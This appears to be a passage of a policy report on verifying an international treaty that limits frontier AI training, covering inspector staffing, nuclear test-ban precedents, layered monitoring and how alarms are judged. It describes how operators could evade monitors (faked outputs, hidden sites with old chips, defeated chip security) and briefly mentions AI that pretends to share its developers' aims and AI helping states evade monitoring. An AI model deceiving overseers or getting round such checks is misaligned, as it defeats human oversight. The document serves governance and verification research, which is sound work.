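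If half of these experts were Chinese, the other half would equal 8% to 24% of the 600 safety researchers, most of whom probably work in Western countries. Losing 8% would be a minor problem, because a growing field could replace them within months, but losing 24% would seriously harm safety research, particularly if the most experienced people left to work on the treaty.

### Why the treaty might still take safety researchers

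By December, Anthropic and OpenAI had made six arrangements with outside evaluators, and all but the one with Accenture were with members of the small group of organisations that test models or study how they work. A treaty body in a hurry would probably approach the same organisations, because their staff can already read a training log and recognise a suspicious result.

Fujimoto and Benz, of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, want AI researchers to take a leading role in arms control. They argue that diplomats and verification specialists aren't prepared for problems such as a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. They write about military AI and ask for joint research rather than inspectors, but their argument would apply at least as strongly to a treaty whose officials have to decide which training methods are dangerous.

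Independent experts may also be more believable than government ones. In the Center for Humane Technology interview, Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security describes a 2020 trade dispute in which China held up live Australian lobsters at its ports, saying they contained traces of metals. Australia tested its lobsters and reported no problem, but this did not settle the dispute because each government had only its own word to offer. Egan concludes that AI verification needs outside experts with less of a stake in the result.

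Many safety researchers have publicly criticised AI companies in their own countries, which suggests that they could be such experts. But some of them work for those companies or own shares in them, and Beijing might not regard a former Anthropic employee as neutral, even if that employee has criticised Anthropic.

A halt might also leave some safety researchers with less to do, though it would probably have little effect on ordinary safety experiments. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a researcher could train a 100-billion-parameter model on about 17 billion extra tokens before needing approval under the MIRI draft. Most experiments on how models behave need much less. The technical body could also make exceptions for safety evaluations.

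Researchers who study how problems emerge in larger and more capable models would lose more, because there would be no new frontier models to study. Other researchers' methods might count as restricted research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings guide a model's training, began partly as safety work and then helped turn language models into popular products. Its inventors would have had trouble telling a treaty official whether it was safety research or restricted research. Some researchers in this position might prefer a job enforcing the rules.

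### The case for leaving them in research

Scher and colleagues say that the conditions for lifting the restrictions in the MIRI draft may include a strong alignment field with a record of solving alignment problems over several years. If the people who could build that record spend those years inspecting data centres, the treaty has to last longer, which leaves more time for someone to cheat or withdraw.

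AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends, rather than predicts, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* says the deal is meant to give both countries time to become confident that their systems are safe. We can use the scenario's dates to estimate roughly how many researchers a treaty could reasonably take from safety research.

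The safety field has about four years from the end of 2026 without the treaty, and about fourteen with it. Four years of work by the whole field equals fourteen years of work by 29% of it, so the treaty could employ the other 71% throughout and still leave as much researcher time for safety as there would have been without it. If the delay were only one year, the treaty could employ at most 20% of the field on the same terms, and if it were two years, at most 33%.

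These percentages assume that the field stays the same size and that all researchers are equally productive. If the treaty recruited the best people, or if experiments on older models taught researchers less, the break-even share would be lower. Breaking even is also a poor result for a treaty meant to increase safety research. Still, the length of the pause matters a great deal. A long pause could produce a net gain in safety research even if recruitment were careless, but a short one that took a quarter of the field would leave less safety research than no pause. The risk is greatest in the first years, when the treaty would need the most inspectors.

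Most of the vacancies would suit people outside safety research, though. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a discussion of the *AI 2040* proposal, describes auditors and inspectors checking that chip companies and factories sell only to licensed customers, and says that something like this already exists. Accountants and customs officers could do much of that work. Frontier companies have far more people qualified to read code than the safety field does. *Total research transparency would be nice* argues that researchers at competing companies have the best expertise and incentives to spot violations. If companies had to publish enough of their work, these researchers would do some of the inspecting without joining the treaty's staff.

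More people are also trying to enter the safety field than it can employ. Fellowship programmes were expected to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, three or four times the number who worked on technical safety in 2025, and some accepted fewer than 3% of applicants. A treaty body could hire from this group without taking anyone from an existing research team. These hires would be junior, and few would know how to attack a chip, but they could help run evaluations or review logs under a more experienced colleague. Supervising them would take up senior researchers' time, but safety research would lose much less than if those researchers left it altogether.

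A slowdown might even enlarge the safety research field. If pacing becomes necessary, Fist and colleagues want companies to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000. If one in ten moved to technical safety research, the field would gain about 500 people, more than the upper estimate of 285 expert posts. But nobody knows how many would be willing to move, or how long they would take to become useful.

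AI tools like those in Choussat and Khoja's plan could reduce the need for human readers as well. If a tool cleared 95% of a company's files, one person could do the checking that would otherwise take twenty. Safety researchers are well suited to testing whether anyone could trick such a tool, but if every inspector used the same tool, one good team could test it.

Access to secrets is a reason to keep active researchers out of inspection, although the sources on treaty staffing contain little about it. If an inspector read a rival company's training code and then returned to a laboratory at home, the company would suspect her of taking its methods with her. She might do so, since she couldn't forget what she had read. Negotiators would probably require a waiting period before inspectors could do related work, or ban them from it permanently. Under the MIRI draft's rules for monitoring researchers,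 she might also be on the list of people to interview. A safety researcher who planned to spend two years as an inspector could end up leaving research permanently.

Expert inspectors could also undermine the treaty by passing on what they learn. In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, one commenter wanted American and Chinese AI researchers constantly present in each other's labs. Another objected that both governments would then learn of any extremely efficient algorithm and could run it in secret. An inspector who couldn't understand the algorithm would leak less, but might fail to notice that the company had broken the rules. It would be better to have a small group of experts inspect the code and ordinary inspectors check everything else.

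### How scientists served the test-ban talks

The nuclear test-ban talks also depended on seismologists, a small profession that could tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could detect explosions together. Its members came largely from national research institutes and had no power to negotiate. For two decades they designed a system for exchanging seismic data and ran worldwide trials of it. Their last trial became the basis for the seismic part of the monitoring network in the 1996 test-ban treaty.

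A similar group for AI could begin before any treaty existed, and its members could keep their research jobs. If 40 safety researchers gave it a tenth of their time, the field would lose the equivalent of four full-time researchers. The group could agree on how to run an evaluation or what a training record should contain. It might not have twenty years, and methods for evaluating AI models go out of date much faster than methods for detecting explosions.

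Arms control also brought seismology a great deal of money. Under Project Vela, which Amodo cites as a model for AI verification, the US government paid for research on detecting nuclear tests. The money helped build a worldwide network of standard seismographs, whose records gave scientists evidence for plate tectonics. The test-ban effort gave seismologists better instruments and more work, rather than weakening their field.

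AI safety could benefit in the same way from money for evaluations and interpretability, which are useful for both treaty verification and safety research. The comparison is weaker for network taps, seals and chip counts, because alignment researchers would learn almost nothing from them, whereas a new seismograph near a test site also records earthquakes that seismologists can study.

A few experts can affect whether a treaty happens. Egan says that a physicist at RAND and others slowed progress towards a test ban by arguing that seismic signals couldn't reliably distinguish explosions from earthquakes. Work on the monitoring network went ahead anyway, and the network has since detected all six North Korean tests. Advising negotiators takes very few people, so it may be where a safety researcher's time would help a treaty most, provided the researcher doesn't overstate a technique's promise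 or the doubts about it.

Scientists have sometimes arranged monitoring before their governments did. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near nuclear test sites in both countries. That July a small American team began recording near the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The Reagan administration opposed a complete test ban and wasn't a party to the agreement. The project showed that the Soviet government would let foreigners put instruments close to a test site, two years before the two governments ran their own Joint Verification Experiment.

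Relations between the superpowers were improving for other reasons, so crediting the seismologists with the later treaties would overstate their role. But their project needed only a small team and a willing host. Fist proposes a version for AI in which OpenAI and Anthropic would check claims about each other's data centres, so that governments could later build on the results. Including a Chinese company would better show that rivals can do this, but would be harder to arrange.

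### Work for researchers whose field is restricted

The treaty would also put many capability researchers out of work. Scher and colleagues think that, of the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the top companies, probably only hundreds are critical to frontier development. They cite David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI lab, who estimated that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large computing budget to build a frontier model. A government planning a secret project would want to hire these people, so the treaty's members have a strong interest in keeping them employed elsewhere.

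After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments worried that unpaid weapons scientists would sell their skills abroad. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up the International Science and Technology Center, which began work in Moscow in 1994 and paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research. In 1992 the United States also passed a law offering up to 750 visas to former Soviet and Baltic scientists with expertise in weapons or other high technology. Scher and colleagues cite the centre as a precedent for monitoring where researchers work, and for using incentives alongside penalties.

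A similar scheme for AI would be affordable. Paying 5,000 people $300,000 a year each would cost $1.5 billion a year. Rodriguez and Cox, in their account of the *AI 2040* plan, put the initial cost of verification hardware in the single-digit billions, which is roughly the same size. The $300,000 salary is an assumption, and the most sought-after researchers earn far more. Many of the others wouldn't need support, because a treaty would leave plenty of legal work in medicine, robotics and running existing models, whereas the Soviet scientists had far fewer alternatives.

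The treaty could pay the researchers who did need support to do safety research, test verification equipment or take the inspection jobs that safety researchers would otherwise fill. As inspectors, they would be very good at reading training code, since they know which shortcuts a developer might take and how to hide them. They shouldn't inspect their former employers, and some would resent enforcing a ban that had ended their careers. Moving them into safety research would avoid the conflict of interest, but some of that research comes close to what the treaty forbids, so their new projects would need more scrutiny than most.

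Funding civilian work is a limited safeguard. Many of the scientists supported by the International Science and Technology Center stayed at their old institutes, and a grant for one project couldn't show what they did with the rest of their time. Russia left the centre in 2015, which ended its work there. An AI researcher could draw a salary for safety work and test forbidden algorithms at home on a handful of chips, far fewer than anyone has to declare. Her job would give inspectors a reason to stay in regular contact with her and give her something to lose, but they would still have to ask what she does outside work.

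## How the parts work together and how a violation would be judged

None of the methods described so far could support a treaty alone, so governments would have to combine several. They would also have to decide what to do when one method gives a worrying result and the others don't.

### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues group similar methods into six layers. The methods in each layer together address all four claims in their framework, from the accuracy of declared work to the absence of hidden data centres. Any layer that worked fully would be enough by itself, and the other five are there in case it falls short.

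| Layer | What it adds | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The most exact record of the program and data a chip used | Features that the chip's maker or owner has defeated |
| Network taps | A view of data passing between machines, including chips already installed | Work that never crosses the tap, and encrypted data without the keys |
| Power and other physical sensors | Signs that chips are busy even when they send nothing | Jobs that fit within the sensors' error |
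| Whistleblower programmes | Inside knowledge of false records and secret sites | Small, loyal teams |
| Interviews | Contradictions between people who would never come forward | People who lie well |
| National intelligence | Evidence gathered without the host's consent | Findings that other countries can't easily confirm |

If an operator ran a forbidden job overnight and sent nothing out of the building, a network tap at the site's edge would miss it, but the power meters would show that the chips were busy. The operator could explain the power use by declaring a harmless job of the same size. It would then have to fake outputs that would match the results when the declared job was rerun, and the engineers who faked them would know about the deception.

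Baker and colleagues describe a way for those engineers to speak up. The company loads its declaration onto a computer in a supervised room, and an employee reads the parts that concern their own work. Representatives of both sides are present, but neither can see the screen. The verifier takes away only a hash, which it uses to confirm that the company submitted the same declaration elsewhere. An employee who notices a missing project can tell the verifier at one of their regular meetings.

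### Which layers fail together

If each of the six layers had a 50% chance of detecting a violation, and the layers failed independently, at least one would detect it 98% of the time. If the three technical layers always failed together, and so did the three that rely mainly on people, the verifier would in effect have only two layers, and the chance of detection would fall to 75%.

The technical layers share weaknesses. All of them need hardware that can withstand a state's attacks, and secure hardware has a poor record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Replacing four million H100s that turned out to be insecure would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each, though external devices are easier to replace. All three layers also depend on tracing chips from the factory to find hidden sites, so chips sold before the treaty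 could escape them all. If developers learned to train powerful models on thousands of home computers, none of the three would be much use.

The other three layers work best when a violation needs many people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, not counting Microsoft staff, while Meta lists 529 for Llama 3 and Google DeepMind lists 1,254 for Gemini. AI systems might take over most of the engineering, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train these systems to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A violator could remove that training, but the people who removed it would know about the violation.

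The two groups of layers are more independent of each other, because defeating the equipment usually requires accomplices. Someone with experience in hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that changing an existing chip's design normally requires several approvals and leaves a paper trail. The hardest case for both groups is a small team using old chips at an undeclared site, which has no monitoring equipment and few people who could reveal the violation.

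### What could start now and what has to wait

Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips and putting up cameras immediately if states let them into the data centres. Baker and colleagues think the layers that rely on people are the closest to ready, and that whistleblower programmes in particular are ready to set up. They expect that operators could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

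| Start | Measures | What holds them up |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Inspectors, chip counts, cameras, interviews, whistleblower programmes, intelligence | Permission to enter, and trained staff |
| After retrofitting | Network taps, power sensors, verification facilities | Unfinished designs, red-teaming, installation |
| With new chips | Tamper-resistant usage reports, built-in licences | New designs, then years of replacing old chips |

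*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the University of Oxford, estimates that with serious effort, rules on data centres could become verifiable within a few years, and that existing hardware would be enough for some agreements. New chips would take longer, and would not be widespread until 2032 to 2034 on the development times Ansari cites.

Work in 2026 has mostly advanced the retrofitted devices. The gateway design by Cankaya and colleagues doesn't require the redesigned hardware that the strongest taps would need, but it lets the verifier see less of what happens inside the site. Baker and colleagues had proposed making a model's answers exactly repeatable by doing its arithmetic in whole numbers, but Cankaya's experiments suggest that this change may often be unnecessary.

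Amodo and Lucid Computing are working on pilots, but Amodo says it still needs companies and governments to decide which claims they most want to check, because some tools can check only one. IFP, the think tank where Tim Fist works, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, which could help settle which claims to prioritize.

### Switching off chips that nobody can verify

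In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues would begin verification before the equipment is ready, using inspectors who have continuing physical access to the chips. As on-chip mechanisms improved, operators could use their chips for more purposes with fewer inspections. Until then, Article VII provides a fallback, which Koopmanschap and Barten summarise. If verification can't provide assurance about some hardware, the operator powers it off and the verifier keeps checking that it stays off. As a last resort, the whole facility could shut down, which is practical because the chips are all in one place and their power can be cut from a single point.

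Verifying that a chip is off is much easier than verifying that it is doing permitted work. At a running site with 100,000 H100s, a 1% error in estimating the power the declared jobs need could hide 1,000 chips. If every chip is supposed to be off, the verifier doesn't need that estimate, because the same 1,000 chips would draw about 700 kilowatts from a supply that should be delivering almost no power.

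The fallback of leaving this site idle would cost its owner $4.8 million a day, or about $1.75 billion a year, at an H100 rental price of $2 an hour, which Baker and colleagues use in one of their calculations. Owners would therefore have a strong reason to help get the monitoring equipment working, but also to lobby against the treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten expect better monitoring to make an agreement more popular, because permitted work could continue.

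The draft's rule that unmonitored factories must stop making AI chips works the same way, but members have no such fallback for chips that nobody has found.

### From an alarm to a decision

Suppose the treaty is in force and the site with 100,000 H100s is in the United States. Its power meter readings for one weekend imply 15% more computing than its declared jobs should need. The gap is larger than the 10% error that Lucid Computing is aiming for, so it is worth asking about. The cause might be a secret training run, but it could also be a faulty meter, inefficient code or a job that crashed and had to restart.

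Under the MIRI draft, the technical body would have to pass this information to both governments. If Beijing raised a concern, Washington would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. Baker and colleagues list increasingly severe ways to respond to ambiguous evidence, which in this case might look like this:

1. **Clarification.** Beijing asks for the weekend's job logs and the meter's maintenance record. Studies of arms control recommend a standing commission of experts for such questions.
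2. **A focused investigation.** Inspectors rerun many more of the weekend's records and interview the staff who were on duty. The IAEA sometimes responds to doubts about a nuclear facility by counting its material again, which is slow and costly.
3. **More intrusive checks.** The tests may now reveal more than a yes or no. The company's own employees examine the declarations, and eventually Chinese inspectors may read the code.
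4. **A pause.** The operator switches off some or all of the chips while the investigation continues.
5. **A partial penalty.** China imposes part of the penalty for a proven violation, so that the United States can't gain from a series of small acts that are each hard to prove.

Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would each reach their own conclusions about a suspected violation, with no neutral court to rule on it, and either could block a decision of the Executive Council. If the United States gave a poor explanation, the outcome would depend largely on what China was willing to do. Baker and colleagues hope that the threat of sanctions or worse would be enough. The deal Daley describes would leave less to improvise in a crisis because it defines breaches and their consequences in advance, though the negotiators couldn't foresee every case.

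Beijing would also want to know whether the company had acted alone. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring host governments and cloud providers to report violations. If Washington reported the weekend's run first, that would suggest it wasn't involved, and silence would count against it. But a government may not know what its companies are doing. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. The main federal agency for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China has more regulation, but divides oversight among several ministries and agencies.

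The timetable is too slow for the limit in the MIRI draft. On the draft's assumptions, the unexplained 15,000 chips would reach the Strict Threshold in about 19 hours, so the run could finish days before the explanation was due. A pause at the start would prevent this, but stopping the whole site for six and a half days would waste about $31 million of computing. Governments would want to know how often this would happen to honest companies.

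### How much an alarm proves

Suppose the operator is cheating in 50 of 1,000 data-centre reviews. A check that detects 90% of cheating and gives a false alarm in 10% of honest cases would catch 45 cheats and wrongly flag 95 of the 950 honest operators. About 32% of the alarms (45 of 140) would be genuine. These rates are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones.

Now the verifier runs another check with the same error rates, based on different evidence.

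| Result | Cheating operators | Honest operators | Chance of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| One alarm | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| An alarm, then another alarm | 40.5 | 9.5 | 81% |
| An alarm, then an all-clear | 4.5 | 85.5 | 5% |

Cheating is likely after a second alarm, but an all-clear returns the verifier's suspicion to its level before the first alarm. If the verifier had ordered a six-and-a-half-day pause after every first alarm, and every site were as large as this one, honest operators would have lost about $3 billion. Waiting for a second alarm would have cut that to about $300 million, but it would also have lowered the share of cheats detected from 90% to 81% and given those still detected more time to cheat.

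These figures depend on the two checks failing for different reasons. If both relied on the same faulty estimate of how much power a job needs, the second might repeat half of the first one's false alarms, and only 46% of cases with two alarms would then involve cheating. This is a reason to follow a power alarm with a rerun or an interview rather than another meter. More layers also produce more false alarms. With six independent layers, each giving a false alarm in 10% of honest reviews, at least one would give an alarm in 47% of them.

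People who begin with different suspicions will draw different conclusions from the same alarm, even if they all reason correctly. An official who thought there was a 50% chance of cheating would be 90% sure after one alarm, while a colleague who began at 1% would be only 8% sure. After a second independent alarm, their estimates would be closer, at 99% and 45%, but might not be close enough for them to agree on sanctions.

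### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Governments disagreed in a similar way in the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban, when Moscow offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, and Daley points out in War on the Rocks that neither came from a technical expert.

The gap between three and seven inspections might have mattered less than better instruments. In an invented example, seismographs leave 50 doubtful events a year, one of them a secret test, and inspectors choose events at random. Three inspections would find the test 6% of the time, and seven would find it 14%. If better seismographs reduced the doubtful events to ten, three inspections would find it 30% of the time. In this example, improving one part of the system makes another more useful.

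Daley argues that when verifying an AI treaty, improving one part of the system can make another worse. For example, better analysis of chip records might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computers are, so the host would want to hand over less. Better AI could also help a state evade monitoring.

The alarm calculation is a simpler example. If engineers make the check more sensitive, so that it catches 99% of cheats but gives false alarms in 20% of honest cases, only 21% of alarms are correct, down from 32%. The check catches more cheats, but a government has less reason to believe an alarm.

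Daley claims only that such conflicts can happen. A seismograph outside the country reveals little about what happens inside a laboratory, whereas many AI monitors would have to be in the same building as the secrets. If hosts could be sure that the equipment released only a verdict, they would have less reason to resist better analysis.

### The dispute over whether verification is possible now

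In September 2026 David Sacks, a top AI adviser to Trump, told Fox News that the United States could not check whether China kept any promise on AI, according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, contrasting AI with Cold War nuclear tensions. The article quotes no technical argument from him.

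Choussat and Khoja take the opposite view in AI Frontiers, saying that low-tech methods can already verify limits on AI development robustly, provided inspectors work inside the companies. In their view, hiding a forbidden training run from these inspectors would be like trying to take off without air-traffic control noticing. Scher and colleagues also believe their draft would be technically sufficient if states implemented it today, though they warn that advances in AI could weaken it.

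Baker and colleagues are less confident, at least about the technical layers. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given three months before the MIRI draft appeared, Scher (2025) called the verification of chip use early-stage research. That is consistent with his view that a treaty could work today, because the draft lets inspectors switch off whatever they can't verify. Choussat and Khoja also avoid waiting for that research, by letting inspectors see the companies' secrets. Most of the remaining research is on checking compliance while the chips keep running and the secrets stay hidden.

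These positions therefore depend partly on whether governments would accept the intrusion or the cost. Neither the United States nor China has offered to admit the other's inspectors to its AI companies. According to the Associated Press, a social media account linked to Chinese state media said before the September summit that substantive talks could begin only after the United States had shown that safety rules worked on its own companies. If neither country will admit the other's inspectors, Sacks is right in practice, regardless of what inspectors could have done.

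The number of hidden chips also matters, as does the amount of computing a dangerous project would need. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could reach the MIRI draft's ceiling in little more than a day, but would take more than three years to reach a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP. Someone who accepts the higher ceiling therefore has far longer to find the cluster than someone who thinks the lower one is necessary. A physical count could narrow the uncertainty about the number of chips, but nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous.

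The 1963 negotiators got past their disagreement by leaving underground tests out of the treaty and banning all other tests, which states could detect without on-site inspectors. An AI agreement could likewise begin by covering only the largest training runs. Scher and colleagues chose their low ceiling because they fear a higher one might permit a catastrophe, so they would probably find such a treaty easier to verify but not safe enough.
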